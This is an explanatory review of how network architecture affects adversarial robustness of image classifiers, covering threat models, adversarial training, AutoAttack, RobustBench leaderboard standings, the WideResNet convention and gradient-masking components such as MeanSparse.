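# How Network Architecture Affects Adversarial Robustness in Empirical and Certified Benchmarks

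## What is measured, and which networks are compared

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer after someone has altered its input to make it fail. In about 2013, researchers noticed that image classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary photographs misclassify altered copies that look identical to a person, which are called adversarial examples. Thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed, and most of the defences change how a network learns. A smaller literature examines whether the network's architecture affects robustness when everything else is equal, comparing convolutional networks with transformers and deep networks with wide ones. The answer depends in part on how robustness is measured. Empirical benchmarks attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly, while certified benchmarks count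 the images for which they can prove that no attack of a given size would succeed.

### Threat models

A classifier f takes an image x, a long list of numbers, and returns a score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, defines a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector δ for which the top class of f(x + δ) differs from the true label y. The vector δ must come from an allowed set Δ, called the threat model, which is nearly always a ball, {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}. With p = ∞, ε limits the largest change in any single pixel value, and with p = 2, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker knows the whole network, including its weights.

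A few settings account for most published results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32 and in colour, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The usual limit on perturbations for both is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each red, green or blue value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 benchmark with ε = 0.5. ImageNet has 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its limit is ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255.

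Scores under different norms are not comparable. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and moving every one by 8/255 produces a change with Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can move one value halfway across its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Croce and colleagues use ε small enough that the true label should not change, and they regard robustness at this scale as necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary networks do not have even this robustness. A conventionally trained network in the Model Zoo, the catalogue of networks that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the leaderboard, has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255.

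### Adversarial training

Most entries that do better descend from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking the current network and then updating its weights on the perturbed images.

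Projected gradient descent (PGD) carries out the inner step. It starts from a random point within ε of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the network more. Under the ℓ∞ norm it keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Then it projects: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. One round is

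x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) )

where Π is the projection, and the attack repeats this a set number of times. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. A value that always moved the same way would travel 14, so the projection does real work.

Gradient-based search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that the search usually comes close to the highest loss on those networks, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

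The same paper introduced architecture as a factor in robustness. For a fixed threat model, the lowest value the min-max problem can reach depends on what the network can represent, and separating whole balls of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images. A residual network ten times wider than the original did better.

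A second training objective appears in much of the later work. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into images the network already gets wrong and images it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

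The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the output can change as the input moves within the ball, regardless of the label. D compares two sets of class probabilities and is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much clean accuracy training gives up for robustness. When they raised it from 1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72% and accuracy under PGD rose from 44.68% to 50.64%. If two architectures are trained at different β, the difference in their accuracies may therefore come from β alone.

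### Robust overfitting and synthetic data

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training harms robustness on test images, whereas long ordinary training seldom harms test accuracy. After a certain point, the robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, the error under attack was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and 51.4% by the end. Stopping at the best point was enough for plain PGD training to match the 43.4% error reported for TRADES.

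More training data also improves robustness, and the data can be synthetic. Synthetic data are images from a generative model trained only on the benchmark's training set. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, drew new images from the generator and labeled them with the classifier, then ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images. Their best model reached 66.10% robust accuracy, against 57.14% for the previous best without extra data. The generated images need not be realistic, since even blurry samples from a simple Gaussian fit to each class added 0.93 points.

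In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better generator, raised the record to 70.69%, and reported that its images eliminated robust overfitting. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the same images for certified training, in a mix of 30% real and 70% generated.

### Robust accuracy from above, certified accuracy from below

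PGD is an awkward yardstick, because the tester has to pick a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing left to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. It starts with a step of 2ε, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
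- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class, divided by the spread among the top scores. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

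An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The second attack includes a division because a network can block PGD by multiplying all its scores by a large constant. Its answers stay the same, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. One defence in Croce and Hein's survey had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE alone but 0.00% under the full set. By contrast, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only three percentage points below its reported figure, to 44.04%.

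Still, no set of attacks can prove that a network is safe. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 clean test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 90, so robust accuracy is 55%. The 35 are certain failures, but some of the remaining 55 may also have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Now suppose a verifier proves, for 40 of the 55, that no perturbation in the threat model changes the answer. Certified accuracy is then 40%, and true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the other 15 images have neither a known attack nor a proof. A better attack may lower the upper figure and a better verifier may raise the lower one, even if the network itself doesn't change.

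Croce and colleagues note that closing the gap exactly is NP-hard for norm balls, even with single-layer networks. The gap can still be narrow. For one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Its designers had trained it for certification, and without such training, certified bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy. Most certificates come from certified training with interval bounds, networks with a small Lipschitz constant, or randomized smoothing.

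### The network families

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, typically 3 by 3 positions, and applies the same weights everywhere. This design assumes locality, meaning that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and translation equivariance, meaning that if an object moves, its features move with it and otherwise stay the same. The region of pixels that influences each feature grows as layers are added, but *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that it remains centred on the feature's location.

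ResNets are convolutional networks made of residual blocks. Each block adds a correction to its input, x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)), and the direct path from input to output makes very deep networks trainable. The number in names like ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is the number of layers. PreActResNet-18 applies normalisation and activation before each convolution instead of after it.

The WideResNet, from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), trades depth for width. A network named WRN-d-k has depth d and widening factor k. The CIFAR version has one convolution followed by three groups of N blocks each, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels at resolutions of 32, 16 and 8 pixels. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as 6N + 4, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group, and it has 36.5 million parameters. The parameter count grows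 linearly with the number of blocks but with the square of the width, so doubling the width from WRN-40-4 to WRN-40-8 raises it from 8.9 million to 35.7 million. WRN-70-16, which follows the same design, has about 267 million.

Vision transformers have far fewer built-in assumptions about image structure. In the design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector and adds a learned code for its position. Layers of self-attention, which let each patch use information from every other patch, then alternate with small networks that process each patch separately. Cutting the image into patches is almost the only step that uses its two-dimensional layout, so the network must learn all other spatial relations. ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. The number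 after the slash in a model's name is the patch size, so ViT-B/2 divides a CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

Transformers' weak assumptions about images lowered their clean accuracy when training data was limited. Trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. They matched or beat the ResNets only after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images. These networks had standard rather than adversarial training, so the result does not by itself establish how much data a robust transformer needs.

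Three other families combine features of convolutional networks and transformers. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, shifts those windows from layer to layer, and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. This gives it the locality and shrinking resolutions of a convolutional network. XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. ConvNeXt is convolutional throughout but copies the layout of transformers, with a first layer that cuts the image into patches, 7-by-7 filters that each act on a single channel, and transformer-style normalisation. Comparing Swin with ConvNeXt is therefore a much weaker test of locality than comparing ViT with ResNet.

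### Confounders

A benchmark score depends on how a network is trained and tested, as well as on its architecture. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 in two settings. Its robust accuracy rose from 63.35% with 1 million generated images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs (each a pass's worth of training) to 67.31% with 20 million images, batches of 2,048 and 2,400 epochs. Five repeats of the first setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so the random seed doesn't explain the four-point gain.

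Data can also matter more than network size. In the Model Zoo, a PreActResNet-18 trained with synthetic data scores 58.50%, while a WRN-70-16 trained without it scores 57.14% despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports a similar reversal between a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-20.

Networks with equal parameter counts can also differ in compute. ViT-B/2 and ViT-B/4 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/2 processes four times as many patches on a CIFAR image. Adversarial training multiplies any such difference, since it takes more than ten times as much compute as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

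The optimiser and the augmentation also vary. Wang and colleagues trained their WideResNets with stochastic gradient descent, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained both transformers and ResNets with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Gowal and colleagues observed in 2021 that augmentations beyond random flips and crops had not yet helped adversarial training, so a recipe that suits clean accuracy may not work for adversarial training.

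Finally, the choice of attack can change which defence ranks higher. In Croce and Hein's survey, one defence had higher accuracy than another under APGD-CE (71.40% against 61.74%) but lower accuracy once all four attacks had run (36.45% against 59.53%).

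## What the leaderboards show, and why WideResNet became the baseline

WideResNets hold nearly all the top places on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while Swin and ConvNeXt models lead on ImageNet. Because the networks also differ in training and size, a higher rank alone does not show that an architecture is more robust. Entries that share a training method allow a better comparison. The history of the field also helps explain the rankings.

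### How RobustBench ranks networks

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves and publish the result with the network's architecture, venue and notes on its training data. Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it solves no optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being more robust. Ordinary convolutional networks and transformers satisfy the rules, but randomized smoothing does not. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. RobustBench accepts deterministic networks with certificates, though few people submit them.

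The ranking uses the best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced. A separate column marks models trained on extra data, but it counts only real images from outside the benchmark's training set. Synthetic images appear in a note instead, so the CIFAR-10 leader, which trained on 300 million synthetic images, has no mark for extra data.

### The standings in 2026

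On 2 April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard listed 98 defended networks and one undefended network for comparison. The newest entries dated from 2024. The table gives the top five entries and the highest-ranked entry for each of several other architectures.

| Rank | Architecture | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300M synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
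| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300M synthetic | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300M synthetic | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | 50M synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50M synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 20M synthetic | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 22 | ResNeSt-152 | 10M synthetic | 87.30% | 62.79% |
| 37 | PreActResNet-18 | 100M synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| 44 | XCiT-L12 | real images | 91.73% | 57.58% |

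MeanSparse is an operator inserted into a network after training, and RaWRN is a redesigned WideResNet. The first 21 entries all use a WideResNet, two of them combined with a ResNet-152. ResNeSt-152, at rank 22, is a residual network with attention over groups of channels. The highest-ranked transformer is XCiT-L12, at rank 44.

Few transformers have been entered, so their low rank is weaker evidence against the architecture than it appears. Of the 98 defended networks, 74 are WideResNets or contain one, and 42 use exactly WRN-34-10 or WRN-28-10. Only three are transformers, all XCiT models from one paper. The leaderboard has no plain ViT, Swin or ConvNeXt entries, and it does not include the ViTs that exceeded its top score in 2025.

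WideResNets also lead the CIFAR-100 board, which RobustBench last updated with entries from 2024. As of 3 April 2026, WRN-70-16 was first with 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. XCiT-L12 ranks higher here than on CIFAR-10, in ninth place with 35.08% robust accuracy. That is slightly above a WRN-70-16 trained with 1 million synthetic images (34.64%), but XCiT-L12 again used extra real data. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 board, which contains no transformers, WRN-70-16 leads with 84.97%.

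The ranking is different on ImageNet. The table takes its standings from Croce and colleagues, who publish them with the Model Zoo, and most of its parameter counts from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

| Rank | Architecture | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 197M | 78.62% | 59.68% |
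| 2 | Swin-L | 197M | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197M | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L together | – | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 12 | ViT-B with ConvStem | 87M | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| 17 | RaWRN-101-2 | 104M | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 104M | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 22 | WRN-50-2 | 69M | 68.76% | 40.60% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | 26M | 64.02% | 34.96% |

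MIMIR is a training method based on reconstructing masked images. A ConvStem is a short stack of convolutions that replaces the first layer, which cuts the image into patches. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the MIMIR Swin-L as still first in June 2026.

The two tables are not enough to conclude that WideResNets suit small images and transformers large ones. The ordinary WideResNets on the ImageNet leaderboard have about a third as many parameters as the leading models, and none has 200 million. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard also has no Swin-L.

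Small differences in rank mean little. The standard ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the 0.12-point gap between the first two entries is six images. On a different sample of 1,000 images, Reznik and colleagues report the opposite order, with 62.3% for the second-ranked Swin-L and 61.4% for the first-ranked MIMIR network. Self-reported scores add another source of error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits the FAB attack and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images, which puts its figures about half a point above the leaderboard's, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

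### Separating size from data

Several papers submitted networks of different sizes trained with the same method and data, and these entries come closest to isolating the effect of size. The CIFAR-10 scores below are again from RobustBench. The first row is from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 work on generated images, the second is from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), and the last two are from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020).

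| Method | Added images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100M synthetic | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1M synthetic | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | real images | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | none | – | – | 57.14% |

Within each row, larger networks are consistently more robust, with diminishing returns. With 100 million synthetic images, going from PreActResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) to WRN-28-10 roughly triples the parameters and adds 4.88 points of robust accuracy. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the parameters by seven and adds 2.72 points. *Fixing Data Augmentation* also includes a WRN-106-16, which has about 50% more layers than WRN-70-16 but gains only 0.38 points over it. The leaderboard's only transformer series is similar. Going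 from XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 quadruples the parameters and raises robust accuracy from 56.14% to 57.58%.

The last two rows isolate the effect of additional data. Adding real images to the training set of the 2020 WRN-70-16 raised its robust accuracy by 8.73 points, to 65.87%, without changing the architecture. That gain is slightly more than the 7.60-point gap between the smallest and largest networks in the first row. The same comparison shows gains of 6.85 points on CIFAR-100 (30.03% to 36.88%) and 6.03 points on the ℓ2 leaderboard (74.50% to 80.53%).

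Size also seems to help less when data are scarce. *LAS-AT* (2022), which trains the attack alongside the classifier and uses no added images, scores 56.26% with WRN-34-10 and 57.61% with WRN-70-16, a gain of 1.35 points with nearly six times the parameters. Both series with synthetic images gain at least twice as much between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. This comparison is only suggestive, because the smaller networks and the methods differ.

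These entries also suggest that roughly four fifths of the field's progress did not need bigger networks. Mądry and colleagues' WRN-34-10 scores 44.04% and the current leader scores 73.71%, a rise of 29.67 points. The best WRN-28-10, a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues', scores 67.73%, a rise of 23.69 points. That gain came from synthetic data, better training objectives and longer training.

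### What a rank reveals about architecture

A leaderboard shows that an architecture can reach a certain score. For example, WRN-94-16 reaches about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks tried so far, so convolutional networks can exceed 70%. But a leaderboard can't show that another architecture would do worse unless someone has trained that architecture equally well.

The effect of training is clearest where many people have used the same network. WRN-34-10 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard range from 0.26% to 62.83% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues' sample includes three Swin-B networks, each with 87.8 million parameters, whose robust accuracies are 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. At about the same size, the best ConvNeXt in the sample reaches 58.5% and the best ViT 56.0%. The best networks from the three families are within 2.5 points of one another, while the Swin-B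 networks differ by up to 18.9 points.

Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with human judgments and faced the same problem. Their four main networks shared a threat model, but the ResNet-101 was trained for fewer epochs with stochastic gradient descent, while the ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. The ResNet-101 also had fewer than a quarter of the Swin-L's parameters. The gap in robust accuracy between the ResNet-101 (42.2%) and the Swin-L (62.3%) therefore reflects differences in training and size as well as architecture. Reznik and colleagues declined to attribute differences between the wider set of leaderboard networks to architecture, and the same caution applies to robust accuracy.

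### How WideResNet became the CIFAR baseline

Mądry and colleagues chose the architecture in 2017. They took a ResNet from a public TensorFlow repository and made its layers ten times wider to give it more capacity. They describe the result as having five residual units with 160, 320 and 640 filters. With N = 5 units in each of three groups, the depth formula 6N + 4 gives 34 layers, which is why RobustBench lists the network as WRN-34-10. Mądry and colleagues tried only the original ResNet and the wide one on CIFAR-10, so their experiment supported using a larger network, but not this design in particular.

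They also released their code and invited others to attack the trained network. In 2019, TRADES used the same WRN-34-10 and scored 53.08%, nine points higher. Because the architecture had not changed, readers could credit the gain to training. Rice and colleagues later found that some of the gain came from when training was stopped, so using the same architecture was not enough for a fair comparison. Croce and colleagues observed that by 2020 it had become common to test new attacks on the published checkpoints from these two papers, and they warned that some attacks might already be overfitted to those checkpoints.

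Later papers reused both the architecture and the details of its training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used WideResNets for every experiment and tried depths of 28, 34, 70 and 106 at width 8. The same four depths recur on the leaderboard, with widths of 10 to 20. *Self-Gradient Networks* (2020) proposed a new architecture but built it on WRN-28-10, citing that network's common use in evaluating adversarial training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) trained a WRN-32-10 and copied the test settings of an earlier defence "for fair comparison".

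The limit of 8/255 is about 0.03137, but TRADES used 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Six other entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use the same rounded limit, as do the test settings in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training*. Nobody has an independent reason to prefer 0.031, so its spread suggests that people reused existing code, along with the step sizes, learning rates and weight decay that earlier papers had used for WideResNets.

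By late 2020, most CIFAR-10 work used WRN-34-10 or WRN-28-10, and WRN-34-20 was also popular, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Research on architecture also started from this baseline, with *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varying the depth and width of the three stages of "the standard WRN-34-10". The top three entries in the leaderboard printed in Croce and colleagues' paper were two WRN-70-16 models and one WRN-106-16. The convention persists, for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which tests its defence on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10.

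### Merit and habit

WideResNet is a good choice because it is large enough for stable adversarial training and easy to enlarge by increasing its depth or width. In every series above that keeps the training method fixed, scores improve as the network grows. WideResNet's leading scores have also held up under years of attacks on public checkpoints, and few other architectures have been tested this way at that level.

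The evidence that WideResNet is the *best* architecture is much weaker, because direct comparisons are rare and often favor other networks. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* trained both a WRN-34-10 and a ResNeSt-152 with 10 million synthetic images. The ResNeSt scored 62.79% and the WideResNet 60.27%. Part of that gap may come from the ResNeSt's greater depth, but the result still shows that other residual networks can compete. The RaWRN-70-16 also scored higher than an ordinary WRN-70-16, at 71.07% against 70.69%, with both trained on 50 million synthetic images.

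WideResNets with 28 or 34 layers remained the usual choice, even though a deeper network in the same family was more robust. *Uncovering the Limits* compared WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, which have similar parameter counts and each took about five hours to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without additional data and 0.66 points more robust with it.

Researchers have kept using WideResNets because it makes new methods easier to compare with old ones. If a new training method and its rivals all use WRN-34-10, their published scores are roughly comparable and nobody has to retrain the rivals. RobustBench makes these comparisons easier by letting users search entries by architecture. Someone who switches to a transformer loses them and has to rerun every baseline, as well as look for new learning rates and augmentations. If the transformer then does worse under a recipe developed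 for WideResNets, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the recipe is responsible. As a result, the networks that people have tuned most tend to look strongest.

Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that ViTs and ConvNeXts dominate ordinary image-classification leaderboards, while adversarial training still relies on networks such as WRN-70-16. On balance, capacity justified the original choice of a wide residual network, and CIFAR researchers kept it mostly so that results would be comparable. Neither reason supports a claim that its convolutional design is inherently more robust.

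### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as cheap baselines

Because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, researchers who want to repeat an experiment with several seeds or try many settings often use a smaller network. On CIFAR this is ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18, with about a quarter of the parameters of WRN-34-10. On ImageNet it is ResNet-50, which has freely available standard pre-trained weights. *Fast is better than free* (2020), a paper on making adversarial training faster, used these smaller networks on both datasets and reached 43.21% on CIFAR-10 and 26.24% on ImageNet.

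Comparability matters for these networks too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a training attack that needs much less computation, but in which robustness can suddenly collapse. It follows an existing benchmark protocol exactly, with ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets. It reproduces no baselines, so its results can be compared with published figures only because everyone used ResNet-18. Over four runs, its method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and beat the strongest published fast method by 0.46 points. A change of network could easily produce a difference ten times that size.

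However, results on a small network do not always hold on a larger one. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) each have a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10 on the CIFAR-10 board. The augmentation method leads by 52.48% to 51.06% with ResNet-18 but trails slightly, by 57.81% to 58.04%, with WRN-34-10. The 0.23-point gap on the larger network is too small to establish a reversal, but the 1.42-point advantage on the smaller one has disappeared.

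A small, old baseline can also make a new architecture look better than it is. On ImageNet, the models from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) scored 25.32% with ResNet-18, 34.96% with ResNet-50 and 38.14% with WRN-50-2. If a modern 200-million-parameter transformer beats that ResNet-50 by 20 points, part of the gap may come from the transformer's newer training recipe and eight times as many parameters.

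### The loss of clean accuracy

The concentration on a few unusual networks also makes it harder to measure how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. A robust network with 88% clean accuracy has lost 2 points if an ordinary network of the same design reaches 90%, but 8 points if it reaches 96%. Robustness papers seldom report the ordinary network's accuracy. Bunzel compiled it for the 186 robust networks on the four RobustBench boards and also compared them with other references. Average losses were 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary classifier of any kind. Matching by architecture removes some of the difference that comes from comparing a WideResNet with a much stronger modern classifier.

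| Board | Robust networks | Mean change, all architecture matches | Mean change, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 98 | −7.59 points | −7.92 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 20 | −3.50 points | −4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 38 | −17.47 points | −13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 30 | −8.52 points | −8.52 points (30 networks) |

Only 90 of the 186 networks have a direct match. Bunzel substituted a related architecture for another 94, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one, and the remaining two have no match. The substitutes are poor for the networks that matter most. WRN-70-16 gets the reference accuracy of WRN-40-8, which has less than a seventh of its parameters. That accuracy, 95.34% on CIFAR-10, is lower than the 96.00% Bunzel uses for WRN-28-10, which is also much smaller than WRN-70-16. One robust WRN-70-16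 on the ℓ2 board exceeds its reference by 0.40 points but would fall 0.26 points short of the WRN-28-10 figure.

The CIFAR-100 average has a more serious problem, because it includes losses measured against a CIFAR-10 accuracy. Bunzel puts the leading WRN-70-16 variant, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That reference must be 95.34%, which is WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest loss on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, 34.48 points, implies the same mistaken reference. The direct-match average of 13.96 points is therefore more reliable, although it is based on only ten networks.

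Even direct matches compare networks with different training data, and the averages include defences that barely work. The smallest loss among direct matches on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, 2.18 points, comes from a ResNet-18 with 1.35% robust accuracy. Individual cases are more informative. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% clean accuracy, 3.56 points below Bunzel's figure for the ordinary version. The loss has more than halved on a slightly smaller network of the same family, while robust accuracy has risen by about 23 points.

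## Architectural gains that shrank under stronger attacks

For nearly every network on RobustBench, the AutoAttack score and the best known score differ by at most a few hundredths of a point. They differ by more than half a point for only five of the 136 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ leaderboards. Each of the five has an unusual component built into an otherwise ordinary network. Four have a published counterpart without the component, and each counterpart is more robust.

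### How a component hides gradients

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients to search for adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) says a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial example. The search then cannot find adversarial examples that still exist, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

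Suppose a component h sits in the middle of a network, with early layers z before it and late layers g after it, so that the scores are g(h(z(x))). By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack needs is

∇ₓL = J_z(x)ᵀ · J_h(z)ᵀ · ∇L

where J_z and J_h are the matrices of derivatives of z and h, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of h. If h rounds its input, it is flat almost everywhere. J_h is then zero, and so is the whole product. If h jumps between values or adds random noise, the product is nonzero but says little about what happens a short distance away.

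An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real component h on the forward pass but replaces its Jacobian J_h with the derivatives of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If h changes its input only slightly, the simplest approximation is the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged. A bad approximation can weaken the attack but can't produce a false success, because the attacker still tests the final image on the real network.

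Two other methods are common. A transfer attack finds adversarial images for a copy of the network without the component and tries them on the full network. Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their channel's average with the average itself. The rationale is that small variations around the average contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. Within this range around the average, the output is constant and its derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't show an attack that pushing a feature further would move it out of the range and change the model's prediction.

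RobustBench gives scores for MeanSparse under both versions of APGD with BPDA. The CIFAR ℓ∞ rows below come from the leaderboards, and the other three come from the Model Zoo of Croce and colleagues, which lists only the best known score.

| Benchmark | Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
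| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 84.97% | – | 84.33% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 59.56% | – | 58.92% |
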